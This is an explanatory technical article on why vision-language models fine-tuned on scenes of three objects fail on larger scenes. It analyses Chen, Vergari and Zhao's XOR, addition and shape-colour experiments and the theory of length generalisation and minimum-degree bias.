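# Why vision-language models fine-tuned on small scenes fail on larger ones

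## Fine-tuning, scene size and what it means to learn a rule

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Most current VLMs combine an image encoder with a language model. Developers adapt them to a task by end-to-end fine-tuning, which is further training on pairs of inputs and target outputs, with no separate module for recognising objects or applying a rule. When the training images contain few objects, the fine-tuned model can answer almost perfectly on new images of the same kind but do no better on images with more objects than it did before fine-tuning, even though the same rule determines the right answer in both.

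Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, built a very simple case of this. Each image shows a row of three handwritten digits, all of them 0 or 1, and the model has to give their XOR, which is 1 if the row contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. For "100" the answer is 1. After training on 10,000 such images, the model gets rows of five. Nothing about XOR changes on the way from three to five. Writing ⊕ for the XOR of two digits, one computes

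z₁ = n₁ ⊕ n₂, then z₂ = z₁ ⊕ n₃, then z₃ = z₂ ⊕ n₄,

and so on until the row ends. The number of objects that the rule must take into account (three in training, five in the test) is the scene size. The rule that produced the labels, which gives an answer for scenes of every size, is the intended function.

### From pixels to an answer

The main experiments used the version of Qwen2.5-VL with about seven billion parameters. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the system first resizes an image so that its height and width are multiples of 28 pixels, then cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide. A vision transformer, the image encoder, turns each patch into a vector of 1,280 numbers. In 28 of its 32 layers, a patch exchanges information only with other patches inside a window of at most 112 by 112 pixels; in the other four, it exchanges information with patches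 across the whole image. A small network called the merger then joins four neighbouring patch vectors end to end and converts them into one vector of the length that the language model uses for its text tokens (words or pieces of words). This vector, called a visual token, represents a square of 28 by 28 pixels.

Visual tokens then enter the language model's context in the same way as the embeddings of text tokens, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains in its summary of the design. The usual order is system text, visual tokens, then the question, as in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025). The language model produces its answer one token at a time, each conditioned on everything before it.

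A larger scene reaches the language model as either a longer sequence of visual tokens or a more crowded one. If each handwritten digit fills a square of 84 by 84 pixels, it takes up nine tokens, so a row of three makes 27 and a row of five makes 45. If the experimenter instead fits five digits into the frame that held three, the count stays at 27 and each digit gets fewer tokens. The sequence gets longer only in some model families. The original Qwen-VL resized every image to 448 by 448 pixels and always passed on the same number of tokens, while the token count has varied with image size from Qwen2-VL onwards, as *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) describes. The newer Qwen3-VL keeps the arrangement of encoder, merger and language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

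Each token in this pipeline corresponds to a square of pixels, and the pipeline never produces a list of objects. The model has to work out from the tokens where one digit ends and the next begins, and how many digits there are.

### What the loss measures

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make the target text more probable. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced the early VLM LLaVA, gives the quantity as a product over the tokens x₁, x₂, … of the answer:

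p(answer | image, instruction) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | image, instruction, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this product, which is called the next-token loss. The probabilities are conditioned on the image and the instruction, but only the answer tokens, including the marker that ends the answer, count towards the loss.

For XOR the answer is essentially one token, so the loss on the image "100" is −log p("1"). If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.105, and at 0.99 it is about 0.010. The loss has no term for the digits themselves, so it doesn't depend on how the model arrived at that probability. The model may have read the three digits and combined them, or it may have learned to tell apart the eight possible rows and attached an answer to each. It may even have misread two of the digits, since two errors cancel out under XOR. *Logit Lens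 Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the related observation that the next-token loss contains no incentive to preserve the image content that the visual tokens carry at the start.

Chen, Vergari and Zhao state the rule in the prompt ("Y is the XOR of these binary digits"), but training does not require the model to use it. The sentence is the same in every three-digit training example, and the loss does not penalize a model that ignores it and fits the labels some other way. The way the final model was chosen does not favor the rule either. During training, the experimenters measured the loss on separate validation images every 100 steps and kept the version with the lowest value, but those images also contain three digits.

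The picture changes somewhat if the target text includes written intermediate steps, a chain of thought, because the loss then covers the steps too.

### A shift without overlap

Statisticians use the term covariate shift when the distribution of inputs, P(x), differs between training and test but the rule P(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input x, stays the same. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) credits this formulation to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. Test data are in-distribution if they follow the training distribution and out-of-distribution otherwise.

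The classical remedy is to reweight the training examples, giving more weight to those that are common in the test, as *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift* (2019) explains. Each example's loss gets multiplied by

w(x) = P_test(x) / P_train(x).

If "111" were twice as common in the test data as in the training data, its training images would count double. This weighting works well when the training data contain at least some of everything in the test data.

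With three digits in training and five in the test, the training images cover none of the test distribution. Every training image has probability zero under that distribution and so receives weight zero, which makes the weighted loss zero for every model. For the test images the ratio is undefined, because its denominator is zero. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, analyse the milder case in which the test distribution covers the training data and extends beyond them, such as a mixture of three-digit and five-digit rows. They prove that the weighted loss is then lower than the true test loss for any classifier, because it omits the loss on inputs outside the training range. They fix this by adding labelled examples of those inputs to the training set. In the XOR case this would mean training on some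 rows of five, which is reasonable in practice but would no longer test whether training on three was enough.

The training distribution does not define P(y|x) for images it never produces. When researchers write that P(y|x) "stays the same" for five digits, they rely on the intended function, which they fixed for all sizes before drawing any images.

Lack of overlap can't be the full explanation, though. Chen, Vergari and Zhao also test on three-digit rows in which every digit is red, and a training set without red digits contains none of those images either. The two shifts differ in what they do to the hidden values that determine the label. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, describe each problem instance as a list of such values. The rule computes the label from that list, and a separate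 "data format" turns the list into the model's input. A red "100" has the same hidden list as a white one, (1, 0, 0), and only the format has changed. A row of five digits has two more entries, and no training image shows how a fourth or fifth entry affects the label.

They also distinguish the size of a problem from the size of its input. In their addition example, "1 + 1234" is a shorter string than "123 + 123" but a larger problem, because one of its numbers has four digits. Similarly, a large picture of three digits produces more visual tokens than a small one, but both have a scene size of three.

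### New combinations, more objects, more steps

"Larger scene" runs together things that can vary separately, and the experiments are hard to compare without pulling them apart.

An image can combine familiar attributes in a new way without containing more objects. For example, a model trained on red squares, red circles and blue circles may be shown a blue square. *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (2024) treats generalisation to new combinations and generalisation to longer inputs as two properties, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

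An image can also contain more objects without requiring a longer chain of computation. *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* (Madan, Haresh and colleagues, 2026) includes a search task of this sort, in which the model must decide whether a red L is present among red Ts and green Ls. Training images have fewer than ten distractors, and the harder test images have more than ten. More letters add clutter, but a system could check them all in parallel.

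Other problems need more steps. In another task by Madan and colleagues, the image shows switches joined by arrows. Along the path, each unpressed switch changes a number by one, upward at first, and each pressed switch reverses the direction of change. This requires state tracking, which means keeping a running result and updating it at each new element. They define the length of a problem as the minimum number of steps needed to solve it, and length generalisation is success on problems longer than any in training. All their arithmetic is modulo 3, so the state never takes a value that was absent from training.

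A problem can require more steps without having more elements. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) varies the two separately in logic puzzles written in English. Each puzzle has between 5 and 30 basic statements and requires a reasoning depth of 0 to 6.

Most tests on larger scenes change several of these ingredients at once. Working through a row of m digits in order takes m − 1 XOR operations, so going from three digits to five adds two objects and doubles the operations from two to four. Chen, Vergari and Zhao's two other tasks each involve a different mixture. In one, the model must say whether all shapes of the same kind share a colour. Three shapes give 3 pairs to compare and five give 10, but no comparison depends on the outcome of another. In the other, the model must add two handwritten numbers. The "three-digit" images already hold six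 digits, carries can pass from column to column, and sums of five-digit numbers are mostly longer than any answer the model produced in training, whereas XOR answers are always 0 or 1. In any of these tasks, a wrong answer may come from misreading the objects or from failing to combine them, and accuracy on the final answer alone doesn't show which.

### Two senses of having learned a function

Whether a model "learned XOR" from rows of three depends on what one means by a function. A function can be the complete set of its input-output pairs or a rule for computing the output from the input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* draws this distinction. Lecture notes from the Chennai Mathematical Institute illustrate it with sorting algorithms, which all define the same set of pairs but differ greatly as procedures.

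In the first sense, a model has learned the intended function if its output matches the function's on every input. A model may match the function only up to a certain input size. For example, a table with one row for each of the eight strings of three binary digits can give the correct XOR for all of them, but it has no entry for a longer string such as "10010".

In the second sense, the model has learned the function if it uses a procedure that works at any size, such as updating a running result with each digit. On rows of three, this procedure and the table give the same answers, so they have the same loss. Zhang and colleagues mean this second sense when they ask whether a network has learned to "emulate the correct reasoning function".

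Real networks complicate the second sense because they have limited capacity. Zhang and colleagues set the parameters of BERT, an older language model, by hand so that it carries out a correct step-by-step proof procedure on their puzzles. With n layers, it solves every puzzle that needs at most n − 2 steps. The guarantee doesn't extend to puzzles that need more steps because the network has too few layers, which is a different defect from having the wrong rule. It seems fair to say that such a network has learned the procedure and to report the limit separately.

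Theorists avoid the problem by putting the requirement on the learning algorithm. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025), a learner receives labelled examples up to length N and outputs a program, which should match the target function on longer inputs too. Under the weaker of two definitions, adapted from Gold (1967), the learner need only succeed on each function for every N above some threshold. The stronger definition requires a way to compute a sufficient N from the function's complexity. Under either definition, whether three digits are enough depends on the learner and the set of functions it might have to learn.

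Two more terms describe what a model may learn instead of the intended function. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data like the training data but fails when the distribution changes. Zhang and colleagues use the term "statistical feature" for a property of an example that correlates strongly with its label without determining it, such as the number of rules in a logic puzzle. A model that relies on a statistical feature is often taking a shortcut. The eight-row table is also a shortcut, even though it is never wrong within its range.

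## Training on three objects and testing on five and seven

Chen and colleagues ran their experiment on addition, XOR and the rule about shapes and colours. For each task they fine-tuned a model on scenes of three objects and tested it on new scenes of three, five and seven. (In the addition task, these are the numbers of digits in each row.) They made the images with rsbench, a suite of tasks with generators that let the user choose the number of objects. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues introduced the suite in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) to study systems that give correct answers while misidentifying the objects. In one of their examples, XOR on two digits, a model that takes every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0 still gets every answer right. With an odd number of digits the same swap reverses every answer, so a model that made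 it would fail at all three sizes in the experiment.

### The three rules

In the addition task, the two numbers stand one above the other in rows of handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues write the rule for binary numbers, because the circuit in their own alternative system works on zeros and ones. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the bits of the two numbers at position i, counted from the right, and let cᵢ be the carry into that position, with c₀ = 0. Then

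xᵢ = aᵢ ⊕ bᵢ

sᵢ = xᵢ ⊕ cᵢ

cᵢ₊₁ = (aᵢ ∧ bᵢ) ∨ (xᵢ ∧ cᵢ)

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and sᵢ is a bit of the sum. A position passes on a carry if both of its bits are 1, or if exactly one of them is 1 and a carry came in. The VLM sees none of this notation. It gets decimal digits and a sentence defining Y as the sum of the two numbers, and the decimal procedure is the one taught in schools. For 809 + 489, the right-hand column gives 18, so one writes 8 and carries 1. The middle column gives 0 + 8 + 1 = 9, the left-hand column gives 12, and the answer is 1298.

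For XOR on m digits, the rule is

y = n₁ ⊕ n₂ ⊕ … ⊕ nₘ, where u ⊕ v = (u ∧ ¬v) ∨ (¬u ∧ v)

and ¬ means "not".

The third task shows squares, triangles and circles in red, blue or yellow. As a formula, the rule that objects of the same shape must share a colour is

y = ⋀ (shapeᵢ ≠ shapeⱼ ∨ colourᵢ = colourⱼ), taken over all pairs i < j

The large ⋀ means every pair has to pass the test in brackets. A blue square, a red triangle and a blue circle give True, since no shape occurs twice. If a red square replaces the triangle, the two squares differ in colour and the answer becomes False. One failing pair makes the answer False, however many other objects the image contains.

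### Training and testing

Each task had 10,000 training images, 2,000 validation images and 3,000 test images. The prompt described the image, stated the rule in English and asked for Y. The description gave the number of objects ("The image shows 3 handwritten binary digits"), so the model did not have to count them, but this also meant that the number was 3 in every training prompt.

Chen and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL for five epochs (passes through the training images), updating the parameters after every 32 images, or about 1,560 times per task. The paper doesn't specify whether all the parameters changed. *VLC*, the code release by Chen, Vergari and Zhao, requires peft, a library mostly used to train a small set of added weights while the original ones stay fixed. Training only added weights would also fit with their use of a single 80-gigabyte graphics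 processor.

The accuracies below are percentages of test images with a completely correct answer. A sum with one wrong digit counts as a failure.

| Task | Model | Size 3 | Size 5 | Size 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | before fine-tuning | 26.99 | 6.95 | 1.85 |
| Addition | after fine-tuning | 79.65 | 2.53 | 1.35 |
| XOR | before fine-tuning | 71.73 | 49.51 | 50.05 |
| XOR | after fine-tuning | 99.83 | 46.55 | 51.95 |
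| Shape and colour | before fine-tuning | 65.05 | 62.11 | 66.60 |
| Shape and colour | after fine-tuning | 99.97 | 64.28 | 57.76 |

On scenes with three objects, the fine-tuned models made five mistakes in 3,000 on XOR and one on shape and colour. None of this accuracy carried over to larger scenes. In two cases, the fine-tuned model did clearly worse than the original. It got about 76 images right on five-digit addition, compared with about 209 before, and its accuracy on seven shapes fell by almost nine points. Both drops are too large to be explained by chance in which test images the generator drew. The drop on seven-digit addition, from about 56 correct answers to about 40, could be chance.

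The XOR results on longer rows are at chance, which is 50% because the two answers are equally common for random digits at every length. The 46.55% on rows of five is also consistent with chance, even though the standard error for 3,000 independent guesses is only about 0.9 points. There are just 32 different rows of five binary digits, so if a model tends to give the same answer whenever the same row appears, its score depends on how many of the 32 it happens to get right, and 15 of 32 is 46.9%.

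A model that scores at chance may still be using the image. Suppose it applied what it learned on three digits, computing the XOR of the first three perfectly and ignoring the last two. It would be right whenever the last two contain an even number of ones, which is half the time. Ignoring just one digit would also reduce its accuracy to chance.

The shape-and-colour scores are harder to interpret. A model that always gave the more common answer would score that answer's share of the questions. Chen and colleagues don't report that share, so 50% may not be the right comparison for 64.28% or 57.76%. The images may also differ in more than the number of objects. In rsbench, digits sit side by side at 28 by 28 pixels each, so a longer row makes a wider image. The suite's standard picture of three shapes is 64 by 64 pixels. If the seven-shape pictures were the same size, the shapes had to be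 smaller or closer together.

The table's comparison is uneven because the original model had five worked examples in its prompt and the fine-tuned model had none. If the examples matched the test images in size, the original model would have seen labelled five-digit problems before answering one, which may explain part of its advantage on larger scenes. Testing the fine-tuned model with the same examples would settle this, but the paper reports no such test. The examples may also have helped the original model on three-digit XOR, where five examples could have shown more than half of the possible rows.

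The error margins reflect only variation between evaluation runs. Chen and colleagues repeated each evaluation with five random seeds, and the results hardly varied (the largest standard deviation in these rows is 0.24 points). This is expected, because they set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, to one millionth. The paper describes no repeated training, and the code release lists a single end-to-end model for each task. A second training run on the same 10,000 images might produce a model with the same accuracy on three objects but a different accuracy on five.

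### How much of each task the model saw

The near-perfect scores on three objects are less impressive given the number of different scenes possible. Three binary digits form 2³ = 8 rows. Three shapes and three colours give 9 kinds of object, so three objects in order form 9³ = 729 scenes. Two three-digit numbers, with leading zeros allowed, form 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 pairs. For the table below, we assume that the generator draws all scenes about equally often, and we ignore differences in handwriting and in the placement of the shapes.

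| Task | Scenes of size 3 | Training images per scene | Scenes of size 5 | Scenes of size 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 8 | 1,250 | 32 | 128 |
| Shape and colour | 729 | about 14 | 59,049 | 4,782,969 |
| Addition | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |

For XOR, the fine-tuned model saw each row in about 1,250 different handwritings, so memorising the eight-row table described earlier would have been enough for a perfect score. For shape and colour, a table of 729 rows would have been enough. With 10,000 random draws from 729 scenes, the expected number of scenes that never come up is less than 0.001, so the training set almost certainly contained all of them. The three-object test images in both tasks were therefore new pictures of scenes the model had seen in training. The accuracies of 99.83% and 99.97% on these images are what one would expect whether the model learned the rule or memorised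 a table.

Addition is different. The training set contained at most 1% of the possible pairs, so a model that had memorised all of them would recognise about one test image in a hundred, or two in a hundred if it also ignored the order of the numbers. Guessing the most common sum, 999, would be right one time in a thousand. The fine-tuned model got 79.65% right, so it must have learned, or already have had, some way of handling pairs it had never seen.

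The model could have learned separate tables for the units, tens and hundreds, and the carries between them. Each column of an addition problem has only 100 possible digit pairs, and each pair appeared in each column about 100 times during training. A model with these tables would solve every three-digit problem but have no table for the thousands. Alternatively, since the underlying language model could already do some arithmetic, fine-tuning may have mostly taught it to read the two rows more reliably.

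Accumulated errors on individual columns can't explain why the fine-tuned model failed on longer numbers. If the model handles each column correctly with the same probability p, independently of the others, its 79.65% accuracy on three columns means p³ = 0.7965, so p is about 0.927. By this rough estimate, if the same skill extended to more columns, accuracy would be p⁵, or 68%, on five-digit numbers and p⁷, or 59%, on seven-digit numbers. The actual figures were 2.53% and 1.35%. For the original model, the same estimate predicts 11% and 5%, which is much closer to the actual figures of 6.95% and 1.85%.

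Part of the collapse may come from how the model writes the answer rather than how it calculates it. Sums of two three-digit numbers have at most four digits, so fine-tuning rewarded the model for stopping by then. About 99.5% of five-digit problems have sums with more than four digits. The model also writes its answer from left to right, and the leading digit can depend on carries from every column to its right, so longer numbers require more computation before the model can write the first digit.

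The limit on answer length can't have been absolute, though, because the fine-tuned model must sometimes have written correct sums longer than any answer in its training data. Only about 15 of the 3,000 five-digit test problems should have a sum of four digits or fewer, but the model got about 76 right. Among seven-digit problems, such a short sum occurs about once in two million pairs, but the model solved about 40 of 3,000. We can't tell from the accuracies whether it retained this ability from the original model or learned it in fine-tuning.

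A breakdown of the fine-tuned models' errors would help explain why they fail on five-digit problems. If most wrong answers were correct sums of the first three columns, that would suggest a skill tied to three positions. If most had the right length and one wrong digit, misreading or a lost carry would be more likely. Chen and colleagues don't publish such a breakdown, but they have released the test images and the trained models, so anyone with a suitable graphics processor could produce one.

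### Larger models and a different base model

The failures may not all be due to the seven-billion-parameter model's size. Chen and colleagues tested versions of Qwen2.5-VL of different sizes, without fine-tuning, on scenes of five objects. Larger versions did better on addition and on shape and colour, but accuracy on XOR stayed around 50% at every size. They conclude that scaling may not improve reasoning for certain functions.

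This is a reasonable reading, but XOR accuracy can miss partial progress. A model that got better at combining four of the five digits but still left one out would stay at 50%, while partial improvement can raise the score on the other two tasks. The larger models in this comparison were also not fine-tuned, so the result doesn't show whether a larger model would transfer more of what it learned from three objects to five.

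The choice of base model matters a great deal. The first version of the study, from March 2026, focused on Qwen2.5-VL. The revised version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, repeats the experiment with InternVL3.5, a VLM from a different family with about eight billion parameters, again using training images that contain three objects.

| Task | InternVL3.5 | Size 3 | Size 5 | Size 7 |
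|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | before fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Addition | after fine-tuning | 92.67 | 37.93 | 13.47 |
| XOR | before fine-tuning | 43.23 | 53.13 | 50.53 |
| XOR | after fine-tuning | 99.90 | 47.87 | 53.57 |
| Shape and colour | before fine-tuning | 59.50 | 78.70 | 51.90 |
| Shape and colour | after fine-tuning | 99.97 | 95.30 | 97.67 |

Only the XOR result repeats, with near-perfect accuracy on three digits and chance accuracy on five and seven. On the addition task, some of the skill now carries over, and the fine-tuned InternVL3.5 solves more than a third of the five-digit problems. But independent column errors would give an estimated accuracy of 88% on five digits and 84% on seven, so this model too loses far more accuracy than slips would explain.

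The scores before fine-tuning are a poor guide to what InternVL3.5 gained in this task. The untuned model got only 0.90% of three-digit sums right, but when it only had to read the numbers and the circuit added them, 85.90% of the answers were correct. It could evidently read most of the images and failed at a later step, perhaps in adding the numbers or in following the five worked examples. Fine-tuning may therefore have produced some of the rise from 0.10% to 37.93% on five digits by making an existing ability usable.

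On shape and colour, training on three objects did carry over almost completely. Accuracy was even higher on seven objects than on five. A model that checked pairs one by one and made independent mistakes might do worse on seven objects, which form 21 pairs, than on five, which form 10. But more objects also give more opportunities for a pair to break the rule, and a model needs to notice only one such pair to answer False correctly. How much this makes large scenes easier depends on the mix of labels.

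Chen and colleagues take the two sets of results together as evidence that fine-tuning doesn't reliably transfer reasoning to larger scenes. The results support that claim, but the InternVL3.5 results contradict the stronger claim that fine-tuning on small scenes fails in general. XOR is the only task on which both models failed completely. It also has the fewest distinct training scenes and is the only task where a partial solution gets no credit.

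As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication. Chen and colleagues ran the experiments on both base models and, as far as the paper describes, fine-tuned each once per task. On shape and colour, the two fine-tuned models each made one mistake in 3,000 test images with three objects, but with seven objects InternVL3.5 made 70 mistakes and Qwen2.5-VL made about 1,270. The scores on three objects did not predict this difference, and with a single run of each model, one can't tell how much of it comes from the base model and how much from chance in training.

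## Why examples with few objects do not determine the rule

Two models can do equally well on scenes with three shapes and very differently on scenes with seven, because a function's values on small scenes don't determine its values on larger ones.

### Counting the functions that fit

XOR is simple enough that we can count the possibilities. If we write the digit 0 as +1 and the digit 1 as −1, XOR becomes multiplication. The product x₁x₂x₃ is −1 if the row has an odd number of ones and +1 otherwise. The XOR of a whole row is also called its parity. Chen, Yang and colleagues pad short rows with +1 to put rows of different lengths in one space, so "100" becomes (−1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Since +1 stands for 0, the padding doesn't change a row's XOR.

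Five bits can form 32 inputs, and a Boolean function gives each of them the value +1 or −1. The eight training rows fix eight of these values and leave 24 free, so 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 functions fit the training data. Only one of these functions is the five-bit parity x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅, and 301 of them, about one in 56,000, match parity on at least 22 of the 24 new inputs.

One function that fits the training rows is the product x₁x₂x₃, which ignores the last two bits. It equals the five-bit parity on 16 of the 32 inputs, but eight of those are the padded training rows, so it is right on only eight of the 24 new inputs.

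Padding makes the problem look slightly easier than it was in the VLM experiment, because it treats "100" and "10000" as the same input when they are different pictures. The training data included none of the 32 five-digit rows, so it was compatible with all 2³² ways of labelling them. This count shows how little the examples constrain the rule, but it doesn't show which function a particular VLM learned.

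### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chen, Yang and colleagues call this kind of problem low-dimension-to-high-dimension generalisation. Let S be the space of small instances and L a larger space that contains S and has more dimensions. A learner receives m examples drawn from a distribution that covers S, labelled by a true rule c, and returns a function f̂. It generalises from S to L with error ε if

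E[ℓ(f̂(x), c(x))] ≤ ε

where ℓ is the loss, x comes from a distribution that covers all of L, and the average also runs over the random choice of training examples.

They prove that no learner can do this for every rule. Take two rules c₁ and c₂ that agree everywhere on S, and let F be the set of all functions on L that agree with them on S. Then

Σ E[ℓ(c₁(x), f(x))] = Σ E[ℓ(c₂(x), f(x))]

where both sums run over every f in F. In other words, the functions that fit the training data have the same average error whether c₁ or c₂ is the true rule. A perfect fit on S therefore gives no reason to expect a low error on the rest of L.

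To see why, we can split L into the inputs inside S and those outside it. Inside S, every f in F equals both rules, so the two sums agree. Outside S, F contains every possible assignment of labels, so each label occurs equally often across F at any given input. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, the total at that input depends only on the number of labels, not on which is correct. With two labels, exactly half of the functions in F are wrong at each such input.

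The last step requires a loss that penalizes all wrong labels equally, but the paper does not state this condition. With squared error and the labels 0, 1 and 2, the losses for the three possible predictions add up to 5 if the true label is 0 but only 2 if it is 1, so the equality can fail.

The same symmetry applies to any single learner. A learner that always infers five-bit parity from the eight training rows gets all 24 new inputs right if parity is the true rule. With the same training data, it gets all 24 wrong if the true rule matches parity on those eight rows and gives the opposite answer on every other input.

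Nobody would set that reversed rule as a task, and this limits what follows from the theorem. The theorem gives equal weight to all 16,777,216 functions, and almost all of them are arbitrary tables. A learner can succeed on the rules people care about if it has a suitable inductive bias, meaning something other than the training data that makes it favour one function that fits the examples over another. Chen, Yang and colleagues point out that, for addition, the learner needs to assume in advance that every column works the same way.

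A strong enough assumption greatly reduces the number of candidates. If the learner considers only machines that read a row digit by digit, switch between two internal states, and answer according to the final state, just two functions fit all eight three-digit rows. One machine switches state at every 1 and computes XOR, while the other switches at every 0. In a row of odd length, the number of zeros is even exactly when the number of ones is odd, so the zero-counting machine is also right on every row of five or seven digits. It is wrong on every row of four. Tests on five and seven digits therefore couldn't distinguish the two machines, but a single training row of two digits would.

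A similar guarantee exists for transformers, which VLMs use for both images and text. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two transformers of fixed numerical precision agree on all inputs up to a certain length, they also agree on all longer inputs. That length depends on how many internal configurations the two networks can pass through, and nothing suggests that three digits would be enough for a network with billions of parameters.

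### The lowest-degree fit

When several rules fit the training data, the network and its training procedure determine which one is learned. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied cases where part of the input space never occurs in training. They found that several kinds of network learn the lowest-degree function that fits the training data.

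Any function of ±1 bits has a unique expression as a sum of products of bits, each with a coefficient. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2

and has degree 3, because its longest product contains three bits. For a finer comparison, Abbe and colleagues add up the squared coefficients at each degree and compare two functions from the highest degree downwards. The function with less weight at the highest degree where they differ counts as simpler. Among all functions that fit the training data, exactly one is simplest in this sense. They call it the minimum-degree interpolator.

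In the padded XOR example, x₄ and x₅ are always 1 in training. The products x₁x₂x₃, x₁x₂x₃x₄, x₁x₂x₃x₅ and x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ are therefore equal on every training row, and their four coefficients only have to add up to 1 to fit the data. In five-bit parity, the longest product has coefficient 1 and the other three have 0, whereas in the minimum-degree interpolator x₁x₂x₃ has coefficient 1.

The same thing happens with every other rule. If a function that fits the training examples uses a padded bit, replacing that bit with 1 everywhere gives a function that still fits but has a lower degree profile. Chen, Yang and colleagues conclude that the minimum-degree interpolator never depends on positions beyond the training size, so it is wrong for every rule that depends on those positions.

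Missing combinations have a similar effect. Suppose the target is x₁x₂ but the two bits are never both −1 in training. On the remaining inputs, x₁x₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, which has a lower degree. On the missing input, this sum is −3, but the correct value is 1. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on this task with 13 irrelevant bits added, and the coefficient of x₁x₂, averaged over ten runs, was close to zero. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) reuses this task and three others to check whether a transformer follows the minimum-degree bias or preserves the target's longer products.

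The mechanism is clearest in the random features model, a simplified network that computes many fixed random functions of its input and learns only how to weight them. In a random function of d input bits, the squared coefficient of a product of k bits is typically on the order of 1/dᵏ, so the model needs much larger weights to express a product of five bits than a product of three. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the fit with the smallest weights, so it learns the shorter product when both fit the training examples.

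For this model, Abbe and colleagues prove the bias in the limit of many features and many input bits. The proof requires that the target depend on a fixed number of bits and that the activation function (the nonlinear step in each unit) meet certain conditions. They also prove the bias for two kinds of linear network when the target is linear and one input bit never changes. This frozen bit acts as a constant, but the network also has an adjustable constant at its output. If the initial weights are small, training fits the output constant fastest, so the frozen bit contributes almost nothing to the fit.

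The evidence for transformers is experimental, as Lintilhac (2026) also notes in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*. In Abbe and colleagues' tests, ordinary multi-layer networks showed a weaker version of the bias and kept part of the higher-degree term.

They also apply the result to a second notion of length, in which the row keeps its full size but training includes only rows with at most r ones. For the parity of k bits, they prove that the minimum-degree interpolator has a mean squared error of at least the square of "k − 1 choose r". With five bits and at most three ones in training, this bound is 16. The actual error is 112, because the interpolator gives −15 instead of +1 on rows with four ones, and −49 instead of −1 on the row with five. The sign of its output is wrong on only five of the 32 rows, so a large squared error in this theory needn't mean that most answers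 are wrong.

### How the architecture changes the bias

The simplest fit depends on the network. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers to compute the product of two of 16 bits, with one of the two fixed at +1 during training. They measured how much weight remained on the true product, from 0 for the pure minimum-degree solution to 1 for the true function.

The weight was negligible when every position could attend to every other. In a second test, each position could attend only to itself and earlier positions, as in language models, and the network had no position embeddings (vectors that encode where each input stands). The weight rose to 0.55 when the two bits came first and the first was frozen, and to 0.47 when they came last and the last was frozen. In the other six arrangements it was at most 0.15. With position embeddings restored, the largest weight was 0.17.

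Position embeddings affect more directly how a model handles larger scenes. Chen, Yang and colleagues analyse a simplified attention layer whose weights depend only on positions. If each position has its own learned vector (an absolute embedding), training on rows of three never changes the vectors for positions four and five, and a layer that starts with small vectors ignores those positions. If the weight depends only on the distance between two positions (a relative embedding), what the layer learns about positions one and two also applies to positions four and five.

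Rows of five contain distances of three and four, which never occur in rows of three, so rows of three can't determine a rule that needs those distances. The layer isolates the effect of the embedding, but it is too simple to compute even three-bit parity, so it can't explain the XOR results.

In one experiment, full transformers were trained to add four-digit numbers written as text, then tested on five-digit numbers. An ordinary relative position embedding failed. A version that measures distances from markers such as the plus and equals signs succeeded, and it was nearly perfect after 200,000 training steps. Its designers had built in knowledge of where matching digits stand in a written sum, so the network didn't have to infer this from the examples.

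### When transformers use bits that never varied

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, found a clear exception to the minimum-degree prediction. Their target was the AND of 20 bits, which is 1 only if all the bits are 1. Half of the training inputs were all ones, and the other half had a single 0 among the first 15 bits, so the last five bits were always 1. In the test, the single 0 appeared among those last five.

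The minimum-degree interpolator ignores the last five bits, so it would answer 1 every time and score 50%. The transformer scored 100%, so it had learned to respond to a 0 in positions where it had never seen one.

Zhou and colleagues explain this with RASP-L, a small programming language for operations that a transformer can carry out and readily learn. Each line of a RASP-L program corresponds to at most one layer of the network. Loops are not available, and a program can compare positions or step to a neighbouring one but can't do arithmetic on them. In this language, AND takes a single line that searches the input for a 0. A program that skipped the last five bits would need extra instructions. They conjecture that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data, and so generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

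- One transformer can solve the task at every length.
- The solution is a short RASP-L program.
- The training data are diverse enough that no shorter program fits them.

The conjecture matched the results on seven tasks. Transformers trained from scratch generalised to longer inputs on counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol and copying sequences without repeats, all of which have short programs. They failed on copying with repeated symbols and on plain versions of addition and parity, none of which has a short program. Accuracy on addition and parity was no better than chance when inputs were at least five tokens longer than in training.

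Even counting failed to generalise when all the training sequences had the same length. Similarly, every image used to fine-tune the VLMs on a task contained three objects.

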